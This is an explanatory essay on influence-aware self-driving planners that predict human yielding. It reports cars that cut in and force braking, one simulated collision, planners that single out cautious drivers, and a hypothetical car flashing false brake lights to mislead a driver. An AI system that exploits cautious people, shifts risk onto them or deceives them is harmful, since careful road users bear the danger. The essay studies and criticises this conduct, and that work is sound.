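# Whether self-driving cars that plan around human yielding manipulate or exploit cautious drivers

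## Cars that expect others to give way, and the complaint against them

A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides how the car moves. Several times a second, it compares candidate movements for the next few seconds, such as holding speed, slowing down or changing lane. The comparison uses a prediction of where everyone else is heading and a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for things the designers want the car to avoid, such as closeness to other vehicles, harsh braking and lost time. The planner chooses the candidate with the lowest total, carries out the first moment of it, and then repeats the comparison.

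A reactive planner predicts what people will do regardless of what the car does, then keeps out of their way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the traditional method, which treats other drivers like moving obstacles. An influence-aware planner uses a response model to predict how people will respond to each action the car might take, and chooses an action based on those predictions. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) calls such systems "interaction-aware controllers" and describes them as having a model of human responses and a cost function.

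Researchers proposed influence-aware planning to make self-driving cars less cautious. Critics have since objected that it makes them too aggressive, because a car that expects people to brake for it will act in ways that make them brake.

### One merge, two planners

Suppose an automated car is travelling down a motorway slip road at 100 km/h, with 150 metres left before the slip road ends. A lorry is passing in the nearest motorway lane, and a woman in a hatchback is 45 metres behind it, also doing 100. The automated car would fit between them, but with only about 20 metres, or 0.7 seconds at that speed, both in front and behind. The British government's Highway Code advises drivers, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, to leave at least two seconds on fast roads.

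A reactive planner predicts that the hatchback will carry on at 100 whatever the automated car does. Merging ahead would then put the car 20 metres in front of a driver who is predicted never to back off, and the planner penalises that closeness heavily. Dropping in behind carries a lower penalty, so the car slows, the hatchback goes by, and the planner evaluates the next gap. The delay is trivial on a quiet road, but on a busy one the next gap may be no bigger, and the car can reach the end of the slip road at a crawl with a queue behind it.

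An influence-aware planner makes a separate forecast for each option. It predicts that the hatchback will stay at 100 if the car hangs back, but that if the car moves in, the hatchback will slow to about 80 for six or seven seconds, until a two-second gap has opened again. Because the forecast includes that braking, the penalty for closeness is brief and the merge saves time, so the car moves in and the woman brakes.

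The driver who brakes for the merging car is yielding, which means slowing, stopping or steering so that another road user can go first. This is also induced braking, because she would not have braked without the car's manoeuvre. A planner that predicts she will yield and one that does not could have exactly the same cost function, with the prediction alone making the merge worthwhile. The cost function includes her lost speed and moment of alarm only if the designers add a term for them.

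Predicting how other drivers will respond can lead a car to hold back rather than push in. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, shows a planner that merges in front of an attentive driver but stays put when the driver seems distracted, because it can no longer count on the driver to brake. *DriveFoundry* (2026), on a recent driving model, includes a worked example at a merge beside a bus. It concludes that because a car ahead may brake or move over if the bus moves closer, the automated vehicle should keep its distance and not assume the gap will last.

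Motorway merging is a textbook example more than a typical situation for the robotaxis now in service. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (November 2026) that California had banned the robotaxi company Waymo from its freeways and that Waymo had then suspended interstate driving across the United States.

Human drivers rely on one another. A driver going through a green light at 50 km/h doesn't check that every car on the cross street can stop. German-speaking lawyers call this the principle of trust. Within limits, road users may assume that others will follow the rules, because traffic would come to a standstill if nobody could. Drivers also rely on favours. As Sadigh points out, a driver who wants to change lanes starts nudging across, and the drivers already there slow down. Scarì and colleagues note that drivers in Germany customarily let vehicles merge onto the motorway,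 but that this habit may be weaker elsewhere. A response model fitted to drivers in one country could therefore wrongly predict that drivers in another will give way.

### Three complaints

Researchers within the field criticized influence-aware planning early on. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) argued that selfish cost functions had done little harm in reactive cars, which stayed out of the way regardless. Once planners took people's responses into account, such cost functions produced cars that cut people off or inched forward at junctions to go first.

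In their simulations, on a road at one-tenth scale, a car that minimises only its own cost function changes lane just ahead of a simulated driver, who has to brake. When the researchers add a penalty for making the driver worse off, the car leaves a larger gap, and with a heavy enough penalty the driver can hold her speed. If she starts out slightly faster, the courteous car merges behind her instead. The simulated driver is an optimiser whose preferences the car knows exactly, so the simulations show which behaviour the cost function rewards, but not how often the car would cut up real drivers.

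People who object to such cars tend to treat three complaints as one: that the car is pushier than a good driver, that it shifts risk onto careful people, and that it manipulates or exploits them. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Pushiness is a matter of manners and fairness, and the standard is how a decent human driver behaves. When Sun and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of real traffic, the courtesy term brought its predictions closer to what people had done, which suggests that ordinary drivers do give some weight to the trouble they cause. An automated car can be rude without endangering or fooling anyone. For example, vehicles from two lanes might be taking turns as they creep past roadworks at walking pace, while an automated car noses in out of turn every time. The drivers it gets ahead of see it coming and ease off the accelerator.

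The complaint about risk concerns imposed risk, the extra chance and severity of harm that one road user's manoeuvre creates for another. A car that gives way to everyone can still impose a lot of this risk, for example by braking hard for every drifting carrier bag. A motorcyclist following at a proper distance would then face, several times a week, a sudden stop that a calmer driver would not have made, with less protection in a crash than the car's passengers have. The car puts a careful person in more danger without taking a gap from anyone or tricking anyone.

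Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, by bypassing reason or by illegitimate pressure; philosophers disagree about which of these is essential. Engineers use the word more loosely. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) notes that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" the actions of a human-driven one, but there the word need only mean control, as it does for a lever. Manipulation in the moral sense can occur without danger or unfair advantage. Suppose a car on an almost empty road flickers its brake lights with nothing ahead, so that a driver far behind suspects a hazard and picks the other lane. She has ample room and the car has taken nobody's turn, but it has influenced her by giving her a false belief. Exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone's situation or character, can be just as gentle. A car might learn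 that one resident of a narrow street always waves others through, and use this to go ahead of him every morning at five kilometres an hour.

Any of the complaints could apply to the slip-road merge, depending on facts the story leaves out. If the woman in the hatchback is alert and the road behind her is empty, the car is at worst pushy. If a van is close behind her, braking exposes her to a rear-end collision. If the planner chose the gap in front of her because it had classed her as timid, the merge raises a question of exploitation even if it goes perfectly. The complaints also need different remedies. Choosing a bigger gap makes the car less pushy and usually reduces the risk, but it would do nothing about the false brake lights.

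### Assertive driving, with and without the right of way

Assertive driving means taking a gap or a turn with little hesitation. The term does not imply fault, which depends heavily on who had the right of way, meaning whose turn it was under the traffic rules. The law usually expresses this as a duty to give way. The Highway Code even states that its rules never give anyone the right of way and only advise when to yield it.

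An automated car on a main road may hold its speed past a side road where a driver is waiting to pull out. It relies on him to stay put, which he is already obliged to do. The automated car on the slip road, however, had no right to the space in front of the hatchback, because joining drivers should give priority to traffic already on the motorway under the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*. Both cars are assertive and correctly predict what a person will do, but only the merging car relies on that person to make up for its own failure to follow the rules.

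Traffic rules differ on how much a car without priority may make others yield. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, the 1968 Vienna treaty behind many national codes, defines giving way as not continuing if that might compel other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. A car that makes another driver slow from 100 to 80 over several seconds might meet that standard. Under the Highway Code's stricter advice on changing lanes, drivers should make sure they will not force another road user to change course or speed at all.

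In German law, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013) requires a driver who has priority to forgo it when the traffic situation requires, but others may rely on this only once they have reached an understanding with that driver. A response model's forecast that a driver will probably brake is hard to describe as an understanding with her. Where a lane ends, the same regulation requires drivers in the continuing lane to let merging cars in alternately, so an automated car that moves in confidently when its turn comes is using a right. British guidance recommends merging in turn only at very low speed.

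Having priority does not entitle a driver to insist on it. Under the Highway Code, drivers should give way whenever that can help to avoid an incident, and should slow down and hold back when someone pulls out in front of them. When careful drivers follow these rules to compensate for other people's mistakes, their braking also becomes easier to predict. A planner can then come to treat the margin for error that the rules were meant to provide as available road.

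Designers face the same difficulty when they try to write courtesy into a cost function, because they have to measure inconvenience against some baseline. Sun and colleagues try three, in which the automated car was never there, did everything possible to help, or carried on as before. They then simulate a human driver turning right as the automated car approaches from the left. Under the third baseline, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous car goes first. Under either of the more generous baselines, it brakes and lets the human out. The choice of baseline therefore determines who goes first, as right of way does for human drivers, though none of the three baselines refers to who had priority.

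### The case for relying on others

Supporters of influence-aware planning reply that there is no neutral way to drive. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) write in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that a car's actions affect what others do whether or not the car is aware of it. The reactive car crawling to the end of the slip road also makes the drivers behind it brake. It then needs a much larger gap to join fast traffic from low speed. On this view, a response model only lets the planner account for influence the car already has.

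The law supports cars that expect others to give way, up to a point. The *Convention on Road Traffic* requires road users to avoid obstructing traffic as well as endangering it, and the StVO forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that traffic cannot flow. Regulators of automated cars have run into the same problem. UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN's forum on vehicle regulations had adopted common safety requirements for automated driving. A month earlier, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal was made to reword the draft's guidance on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic to make clear that cars may interact normally, for instance by using on-ramps, even though this may technically require something of other road users.

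A car can also influence other drivers for their benefit. In one result from Sadigh and colleagues, the car backs up slightly at a junction so that the human driver will go first. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulates an automated car that merges first and then slows to open a gap for the driver behind. Another of its scenarios is harder to classify, because the car brakes in front of a fast driver until he changes lanes, yet the paper presents this as helping him into the widest gap.

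This is a convincing answer to anyone who wants cars that never influence people. It is less convincing against the three complaints, which are about the kind of influence and who bears the burden of it. There is also limited evidence for the further claim that influence-aware cars drive better. Based on simulator studies, Sadigh calls the resulting behaviour more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. The study that introduced the controller had eight participants, according to Scarì and colleagues.

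They then tested a retuned version of that controller in a virtual-reality merging task with 20 drivers, who believed they were only meeting one another. The merging order changed little when the other car was automated. Collisions occurred in 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% between humans. The difference was not statistically significant, but 14 collisions in total are too few to rule out a real one. The drivers spent longer watching the automated car and felt safe less often around it. Thirteen of them noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as aggressive or hard to read. These descriptions conflict with the more communicative driving promised in the 2016 proposal. Some of the extra watching may be due to the simulator's lack of mirrors, but that does not explain why one participant thought the green car could not decide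 whether to accelerate or stop.

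## How a planner learns to count on yielding

The controller in Scarì and colleagues' merging trials is based on a two-level formulation that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016. The outer level searches for the best plan for the car. For each candidate plan, the inner level, which is the response model, predicts what the driver would do.

The fullest account is Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017). It begins with a game in which the car and the driver each predict and influence the other without knowing exactly what the other wants. Sadigh does not solve this game, arguing that no known method can handle it when positions and speeds vary continuously, and that people don't solve games in their heads while driving. The thesis replaces it with a simpler leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the car moves first and the person picks the best response.

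Let x stand for where everyone is now and how fast they are going, u for a plan the car might follow over the next moments, and d for what the driver does with her wheel and pedals. Each side has a reward, R, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The two levels are then:

- the driver's reply, d(u) = the d that maximises R_driver(x, u, d)
- the car's choice = the u that maximises R_car(x, u, d(u))

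A reactive planner could use the same second line, but with one fixed forecast of d instead of d(u). Sadigh and colleagues show the same contrast as in the slip-road example on a poster about the method. The car merges behind a driver it treats as a moving obstacle and ahead of one it predicts will brake.

The researchers inferred the model driver's reward function from driving recorded in a simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward function that would make the recorded actions sensible. The function is a weighted sum of features such as speed and closeness to other cars. If the recorded driver cared much more about avoiding a crash than about losing speed, the model driver's best response to almost any car that gets in front of her is to brake. The planner then predicts that she will yield, even though nobody wrote that rule into the software.

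The car cannot try every possible plan, so it starts with one and improves it in small steps. At each step it calculates how a slight change to the plan would alter its reward. Part of this effect is direct, since a sharper merge gets the car into the lane sooner. The rest comes through the driver's response. It equals how much her response changes when the plan changes, multiplied by how much that response affects the car's reward. Sadigh calculates the change in her response from the fact that, at her best response, no small change of pedal or steering would make her better off. When the car alters its plan, her response has to change just enough to keep this true.

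In a toy version, suppose the car cuts in by an amount m, the driver brakes by an amount b, and her reward is −b² − (m − b)². She dislikes both braking and braking by less than the intrusion calls for. Her best reply is b = m/2, so each extra unit of cutting in produces half a unit of braking. This influence term pushes m upwards if her braking helps the car, and it is zero in a reactive planner.

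The formulation makes the strong assumptions that the driver knows the car's plan and that a single reward function describes everybody. Sadigh defends the first by arguing that the plan is short enough for the driver to extrapolate it from what the car is already doing. A later version relaxes the second by estimating each person's driver type. Sadigh accepts that the model would fail with a driver who was working against the car, but expects it to be good enough for everyday traffic.

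### Merging, blocking and backing up

Three behaviours made the 2016 work well known. The car pulled in front of a driver to slow her down, straddled two lanes to get her to move into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get her to go first. Sadigh and colleagues stress that the optimisation produced these behaviours and that they had not hand-coded any of them as signals.

This is true of the manoeuvres, but the designers supplied the aims. In the tests with people, the car's reward included a term for the desired effect on the driver. To make her slow down, for example, the researchers penalised the square of her speed, and the planner's solution was to pull in front of her. A simulated case is more relevant to the complaints about pushy cars. The car's task was simply to reach its own destination quickly, and it also merged in front of the driver, although its reward contained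 nothing about slowing her down.

Ten people with at least two years' driving experience used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road in two dimensions. (Scarì and colleagues report eight participants, which matches a second study in the thesis.) Each driver met the car both with and without the extra term in its reward. Drivers' squared speed was significantly lower when the car was rewarded for slowing them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001; F compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them). The blocking manoeuvre moved drivers left or right as intended (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). At the junction, significantly more drivers went first when the car backed up (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

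These effects are large, but we would expect drivers to slow down for a car that pulls in front of them. Safe merging depends on how much and how soon they slow down, and the thesis reports that real drivers responded in the predicted direction but did not match the model's ideal driver. In the later experiments, where the car nudged towards drivers to learn their type, Sadigh found a more serious problem. The car's ordinary reward, a compromise between safety and progress, sometimes brought it dangerously close to the human's car and caused collisions in the simulator.

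### The threshold for going first

The decision to merge can be reduced to three numbers. Suppose going first is worth G = 4 to the car, a failed merge costs it C = 50, and the driver behind yields with probability p. On average the car gains 4 and loses (1 − p) × 50, so it merges when

(1 − p) × C < G

which here means when p is above 0.92. A car that is 95% sure of the driver goes, and a car that is 90% sure waits.

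The cost of braking to the driver appears nowhere in this rule. It makes no difference whether she has an empty road behind her or a van on her bumper, so long as she is equally likely to brake. To include her, let B be what braking costs her and w the weight that the designers give to it. She pays B only when she yields, so the car now merges when

(1 − p) × C + p × w × B < G

and the threshold becomes (C − G) / (C − wB). Say that braking costs her 2, half of what the car gains. With a weight of 0.5 the threshold rises from 0.92 to about 0.94, and with a weight of 1 it rises to about 0.96. At a weight of 2 the car never merges, however certain it is that she will brake. If the van makes braking cost her 5, a weight of 1 is already enough to rule the merge out.

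C can also exclude her injuries, if 50 covers only the damage to the automated car and its passengers. Adding another 50 for her would raise the threshold to 0.96, even with no penalty for her braking. C also depends on how well the car can back out. A car that quickly notices she isn't yielding and swerves back into its own lane turns most failed merges into near misses. If that lowers C to an average of 20, the threshold drops to 0.80. Better reflexes would then lead the car to try merges that are less likely to succeed, and at the threshold, one driver in five would have to deal with an attempt that the car abandons.

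The 2016 planner planned around the driver's single best reply instead of calculating p, in effect treating the most likely response as certain. If a driver would yield six times in ten, a planner that treats yielding as certain calculates a gain of 4, while the true average is 4 − 0.4 × 50, a loss of 16. Sadigh lists planning with probabilities among the improvements the method would need before it could be used on the road.

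### From too timid to too aggressive

Sun and colleagues saw selfish cost functions as part of a broader pattern in which cars went from too conservative to too aggressive as researchers got better at optimising driving. They simulated a selfish car and a courteous one in several situations, including the lane changes described earlier.

In a second situation, the automated car is about to turn left across the path of a driver going straight. The selfish car turns immediately and forces the driver to brake, while the courteous car waits in the middle of the junction until she has passed. In a third, an obstacle blocks the automated car's side of a two-way road. The selfish car pulls into the oncoming lane and makes an oncoming driver brake, while the courteous car waits.

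Sun and colleagues' courtesy term penalizes the car for leaving the driver worse off than some baseline, and it corresponds to w × B in the merge example. It does not reward the car for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues chose this asymmetry because people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, and because penalizing the car for all of a driver's losses, including those it did not cause, might make it too cautious again.

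A car that is courteous to one driver can obstruct another. When Sun and colleagues added a third car behind the automated one at the obstacle and weighted the courtesy term heavily enough, the automated car reversed to block the third car until the oncoming driver was safely past. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this maneuver might not be practical on a real road, and that being courteous to many people at once remains an unsolved problem.

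These results all come from simulations that compare two cost functions in the same kind of planner, so they don't directly test the claim that better prediction turned timid cars into aggressive ones. The comparison on the poster, where the car merges behind under one kind of prediction and ahead under the other, comes closer to testing it. Together, the two results support the narrower conclusion that prediction makes it possible for the car to push in and the cost function determines whether it does.

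Some evidence from human drivers suggests that selfish planning can delay the car itself. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which an automated car and a human driver started side by side, each needing to move into the other's lane within 100 or 200 metres. A selfishness factor set how the planner weighed the two sides, from 0 (only the human's goal matters) to 1 (only the car's). In 325 trials with 19 licensed drivers, people changed lanes fastest when the factor was 0.6, significantly faster than at 1. The automated car also merged sooner when the planner balanced the two goals.

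The participants looked down on the road from above and drove with a keyboard, so the times themselves mean little. A subtler problem is that the factor changed both how much weight the planner gave the driver's interests and what it predicted she would do. The planner picked the actions for both cars that maximised the weighted total, then used the ones it had picked for the human as its prediction. At a factor of 1, it therefore predicted that the driver would do whatever suited the car. The selfish car may have done badly because it gave her interests too little weight, or because it overestimated how much she would help.

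### Response models that predict too much yielding

A courtesy weight cannot make up for a bad estimate of p. With w = 1 and B = 2, the threshold is about 0.96, but if the response model estimates p at 0.99 when the true value is 0.80, the car will still go.

Errors that cancel out on average still do harm, because the planner acts on only some of them. For example, a car might face ten gaps where the driver behind would yield with probability 0.90, which is low enough that the car should wait every time. The response model puts five of them at 0.85 and five at 0.95. Its average is right, but the car merges into the five gaps where the estimate is too high, and loses 1 on average each time. A planner that compares more gaps will encounter more of these overestimates.

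In practice the errors also lean towards yielding because of how engineers build the models. One reason is the assumption that the driver knows the car's plan. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in a simulated two-lane motorway in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*. The team included Sadigh and two co-authors from the 2016 work. Their planner solved a simplified game over the next five seconds, in which the driver could respond to the car's current action but did not know its whole plan. It then used the result to guide detailed planning over the next half-second. The car's reward favoured being ahead of the human.

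In a difficult merge that began with the automated car behind the driver, this planner overtook her and moved in front. When the researchers added the 2016 influence term to the detailed planning, the car tried to move across before it had passed her, and hit her. The term made no difference in some other situations. Fisac and colleagues conclude that a car that treats the human as a pure follower can rely on her to make way for something she cannot yet see coming. The five-second game also models influence, so modelling influence wasn't in itself the fault. In one overtaking run, the game led the car to come up close behind the driver because it predicted she would change lanes and let the car pass.

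Expecting too much cooperation can also make a car brake too hard. The researchers tested a planner that looked two seconds ahead and still assumed the driver knew its plan. They put the planner's car behind a simulated driver holding a steady 24 metres per second. At every step, the planner predicted that she would accelerate as hard as she could. She kept her speed, so the car had to brake abruptly to avoid hitting her.

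One remedy is to lower the planner's confidence in its predictions of what people will do. In Fisac and colleagues' model, people are more likely to choose better actions but not certain to, and a confidence setting, β, controls how much more likely. Suppose yielding is worth 3 units more to a driver than refusing. In a model of this kind with only those two options, she yields with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−3β)). This is 0.95 when β is 1, above the 0.92 threshold, and 0.71 when β is 0.3, below it. In Fisac and colleagues' overtaking simulations, the car passed the driver at a setting of 1 and stayed behind her at settings below 0.3. The car could therefore pass or stay behind the same driver, with the same preferences, depending on how much the engineers trust their model.

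A planner can also wrongly attribute a driver's behavior to the car. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes a planner that picks a gap, predicts what the driver there would do if the automated car were absent, and attributes any departure from that prediction to the car. The paper acknowledges that a real driver may be braking because of someone three cars ahead, but defends the assumption as a useful approximation. Under this assumption, a driver who slows for a queue appears to be letting the car in, and she may well close the gap when the queue clears.

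Newer response models are often neural networks trained on recordings of traffic. In conditional behaviour prediction, the network receives a candidate plan for the automated car and returns probabilities for what the people around it will do. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that such a network is risky for a planner to use because it can be overconfident about the car's influence, even though its output seems to be what the inner level needs.

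Recorded merges can overstate how often drivers yield, because people choose when to merge. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 drivers whom somebody might have merged in front of. Half always yield, and half yield only three times in ten. People who want to merge can often tell the two kinds apart from a glance or a slight easing off, so they merge in front of 450 of the drivers who always yield and only 10 of the others. Of those 460 merges, 453 end with the driver yielding, so a network trained on them to predict what follows a merge will put p at 0.98. An automated car that merges without reading the same signs will meet both kinds of driver equally often, so the true probability of yielding is 0.65. With G = 4 and C = 50, the car would merge every time and lose an average of 13.5 per merge.

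Giving the network the signs as an input would help but not fully solve the problem, because the recorded plan is also evidence of what the driver behind did. People abandon merges when nobody lets them in, so if a recorded merge was completed, the driver behind probably made room. When the planner later proposes a completed merge, the network treats the proposal as the same kind of evidence. Tang and colleagues correct this by treating the plan as an intervention and training the network to predict what would happen if the car followed the plan whatever the driver was inclined to do. In the example, this means counting obliging and unobliging drivers in the proportions found on the road, which brings p back to 0.65.

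The error can be even more direct when a single model generates both the car's actions and everyone else's. Some driving software treats a journey as a long sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and learns to continue the sequence much as a language model continues a text. To drive, it generates a continuation that ends in a high reward. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this method fails to separate what the car does from what happens to it. In the paper's example, the same turn at a junction can end in a safe crossing or a crash, depending on what other drivers intend. The model is biased towards expecting cooperation because people cooperated in most of the high-reward sequences.

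Suppose the training data contain 100 immediate left turns. In 80 of them the oncoming driver slowed down and the turn scored 4; in the other 20 the driver didn't, and it scored −50. Waiting always scored 1. A model asked for a score of 4 will turn immediately, since waiting never earned that much, and will predict that the oncoming driver slows down, even though turning immediately scores −6.8 on average. Villaflor and colleagues instead learn one model of how the car acts and a separate one of how the world responds, then search for actions that work well across several possible futures. Their method outperformed earlier ones on a range of simulated driving tasks.

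The problem remained after that proposal. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) still describes sequence-model planners as failing in unpredictable traffic because they wrongly assume that the same action will reliably achieve the same goal. It proposes a planner that accounts for uncertainty without a separate model of how the world responds. In the bus example from *DriveFoundry* (2026), the recommendation is to keep a distance because the gap may not last. This suggests that a newer driving model can draw the cautious conclusion from a prediction about other people, though one example cannot show how regularly it does so.

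A company could check its cars for this error using the records they already produce. It would count how often drivers yielded in the merges that a car attempted after predicting a 95% chance of yielding. The count has to cover the merges the car chose, because a response model can be accurate across traffic as a whole and still be wrong about the gaps its planner picks.

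## How planners single out cautious drivers

The car in the merge example used the same probability of yielding for any driver behind it. Many planners also estimate a driver type, meaning how cautious, selfish or bold a particular person is. This estimate changes the prediction of whether the driver will yield, so the same car, given the same gap, can push in ahead of one driver and wait for another.

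### Selfishness as an angle

One method comes from social psychology, which measures how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Psychologists call this preference social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle, φ, and assume that each driver tries to maximise

cos(φ) × (own reward) + sin(φ) × (the other driver's reward)

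An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and counts only her own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, gives both drivers' rewards equal weight, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other driver's. A competitive driver, at −45°, wants to get more reward than the other driver.

Suppose that if the driver behind lets the car in, she loses 2 units of reward and the car gains 4. Yielding is then worth 4 sin(φ) − 2 cos(φ) to her, which is positive if her angle φ is above about 27°. A prosocial driver therefore yields and an egoistic one doesn't. If a van close behind her raises her loss to 5, the cut-off rises to about 51° and the prosocial driver refuses too. A planner that didn't account for the van would rate her as more selfish than she is.

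The car infers the angle from how she drives. It predicts the path that a driver with each candidate angle would take, gives more weight to the angles whose paths are closest to hers, and keeps updating its estimate. Schwarting and colleagues make these predictions with a game in which everyone chooses at once, rather than a leader-follower game. The solution is a set of choices where nobody could do better by changing only their own.

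They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on a busy American motorway. The baseline method treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as egoistic players reduced the error by 5% from that baseline, giving each driver the single angle that fitted best reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the angle differ between drivers.

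The researchers also simulated an automated car turning left across oncoming traffic. It waited for two egoistic drivers, who kept going, and turned in front of a third, altruistic driver, who slowed down. Without the estimates, it would have waited for the junction to clear, which might never happen in heavy traffic. The turn benefits the car and anyone queuing behind it, but the altruistic driver has to brake.

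### Yielding to aggressive drivers

Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, classify drivers by their attitude to risk. Their software watches a vehicle for five seconds and scores it on behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and zigzagging. It converts the score into a number, θ, which is positive for cautious drivers and negative for aggressive ones. The planner assumes that a driver facing an uncertain cost treats it as

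(1/θ) × log(average of e^(θ × cost))

For example, a manoeuvre that is equally likely to cost 0 or 5 costs 2.5 on average. A driver with a θ of 1 treats it as a certain cost of about 4.3, and a driver with a θ of −1 treats it as a certain cost of about 0.7. The first driver will therefore give up a gap that the second will compete for.

The planner recognises aggressive drivers, yields to them and keeps further away from them. Chandra and colleagues compare it with a planner that assumes every driver is risk-neutral. The second planner can get too close to an aggressive driver, and it can briefly deadlock with a conservative driver while each waits for the other to move.

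It is sensible to yield to the aggressive driver, who may not brake, but the obvious way to end the deadlock with the conservative driver is for the car to go first. A planner that corrects both mistakes would therefore wait more often for aggressive drivers and less often for cautious ones, even if its designers only wanted to make it safer and quicker.

The measured differences were small. Assuming a neutral driver changed the closest distance between the vehicles by at most about 4 centimetres, or 10%. The human drivers used a keyboard, and the team scored their driving in one simulator and planned the merges in another. However, the styles the planner generates are easy to recognise. When shown two clips, 26 of 27 people correctly picked out the aggressive driver.

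### Two types of driver at the merge

Suppose that half the drivers on the motorway are cautious and yield with probability 0.99, and half are bold and yield with probability 0.80. The car still assigns a value of 4 to going first and −50 to a failed merge, so it goes first only if the probability that the other driver yields is above 0.92.

A car that cannot tell cautious drivers from bold ones estimates an average 0.895 probability that a driver will yield, so it waits for everyone. A car that can tell them apart merges ahead of every cautious driver, for an average gain of 3.5, but waits for bold drivers because merging ahead of them would lose 6 on average. In 100 encounters it makes 50 merges. Only cautious drivers have to brake for it or face the risk of a failed merge, which happens about once in 200 encounters. This leaves cautious drivers worse off than if the car waited for everyone,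 and makes no difference to bold drivers.

If three-quarters of drivers are cautious instead, the average probability of yielding is about 0.94, so a car that cannot tell the types apart merges ahead of everyone. Learning to tell them apart makes it stop merging ahead of the bold drivers, but the cautious ones are no better off. A courtesy term that raises the threshold to 0.96, as in the earlier example, doesn't help them either.

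The car can act without being certain of a driver's type. Suppose it edges towards the lane to test the driver's response, and cautious drivers ease off nine times in ten while bold ones do so three times in ten. In evenly mixed traffic, three-quarters of the drivers who ease off are cautious. That raises the probability of yielding to 0.94, so the car goes.

In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) simulate a self-driving car that accelerates on the slip road and watches how the driver alongside reacts. In one run, an aggressive driver sped up half a second later to refuse the merge, so the car moved in ahead of a more conservative driver further back. When the researchers made the first driver conservative, the car merged ahead of that driver instead. When they made all five drivers aggressive,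 the car kept slowing down before it joined.

The conservative drivers in these simulations left gaps of about two seconds, and the aggressive ones about one. The planner was therefore picking out the drivers who kept the two-second gap the Highway Code recommends.

This planner had no collisions in 100 runs of the first scenario, while a leader-follower planner collided in 1% of runs. Traffic on the main road also sped up and slowed down more smoothly on average. These averages can improve even if the same kind of driver does all the yielding.

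Knaup, D'sa and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion*, used small model cars to test how an automated car can find a driver willing to let it in. Two cars followed their leaders too closely for anyone to merge. A person controlling one of them, the "friendly" car, would open a gap if the automated car tried to get in ahead of it. The automated car didn't know which was friendly and had about 15 metres to find out. Each planner that probed the other cars merged in all 12 of its trials, while one that only watched merged in 58%. In this small test, all the planners kept similar minimum distances from the other cars, whether or not they probed.

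### Personality or circumstances

A person's driving style seems to change with the surroundings, though Liu and colleagues assume it does not. Schwarting and colleagues analysed a recorded merge in which a driver looked egoistic while refusing to make room, prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back, and egoistic again after closing the gap. They also found that merging drivers looked more competitive than other drivers, which may have more to do with running out of lane than with character.

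*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) estimated drivers' motives in 219 encounters at three roundabouts. Courtesy was the dominant motive 49% of the time among drivers entering an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at an American roundabout with yield signs, and 14% at a German one with the same rule. The last two figures come from only about 25 encounters each, but the sign at the entrance seems to matter a good deal.

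In the human merging data used by *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), a car was much more likely to go first if it was on course to arrive ahead. A planner that doesn't also account for position will label drivers as cautious when they were simply behind.

A car can also cause the caution it detects. One participant in the virtual-reality trials by Scarì and colleagues reported finding the automated cars aggressive and reckless, and then being much more careful around them and letting them go ahead. A planner might classify this person as cautious and push in again.

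### Who drives cautiously

Researchers often measure caution by the gaps people accept in traffic. In *Effects Of Major-Road Vehicle Speed And Driver Age And Gender*, Yan, Radwan and Guo (2007) used a driving simulator to study left turns. Older drivers, especially older women, turned more conservatively, which the researchers interpret as compensation for reduced driving ability. These drivers were still the most vulnerable group in the more complex manoeuvres.

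The pattern is less clear on real roads. Zhou, Ivan and colleagues (2014), in *Gap Acceptance for Left Turns from the Major Road at Unsignalized Intersections*, observed 967 drivers in Connecticut as they considered 4,652 gaps. A driver's gender helped predict whether they would take a gap, but their age group did not. The observers estimated ages from the roadside, which may have hidden a weak effect of age. Circumstances also mattered, as drivers became more likely to accept a gap of a given length after turning down several others. The median accepted gap was 5.7 seconds at one junction and about 10 seconds at three others.

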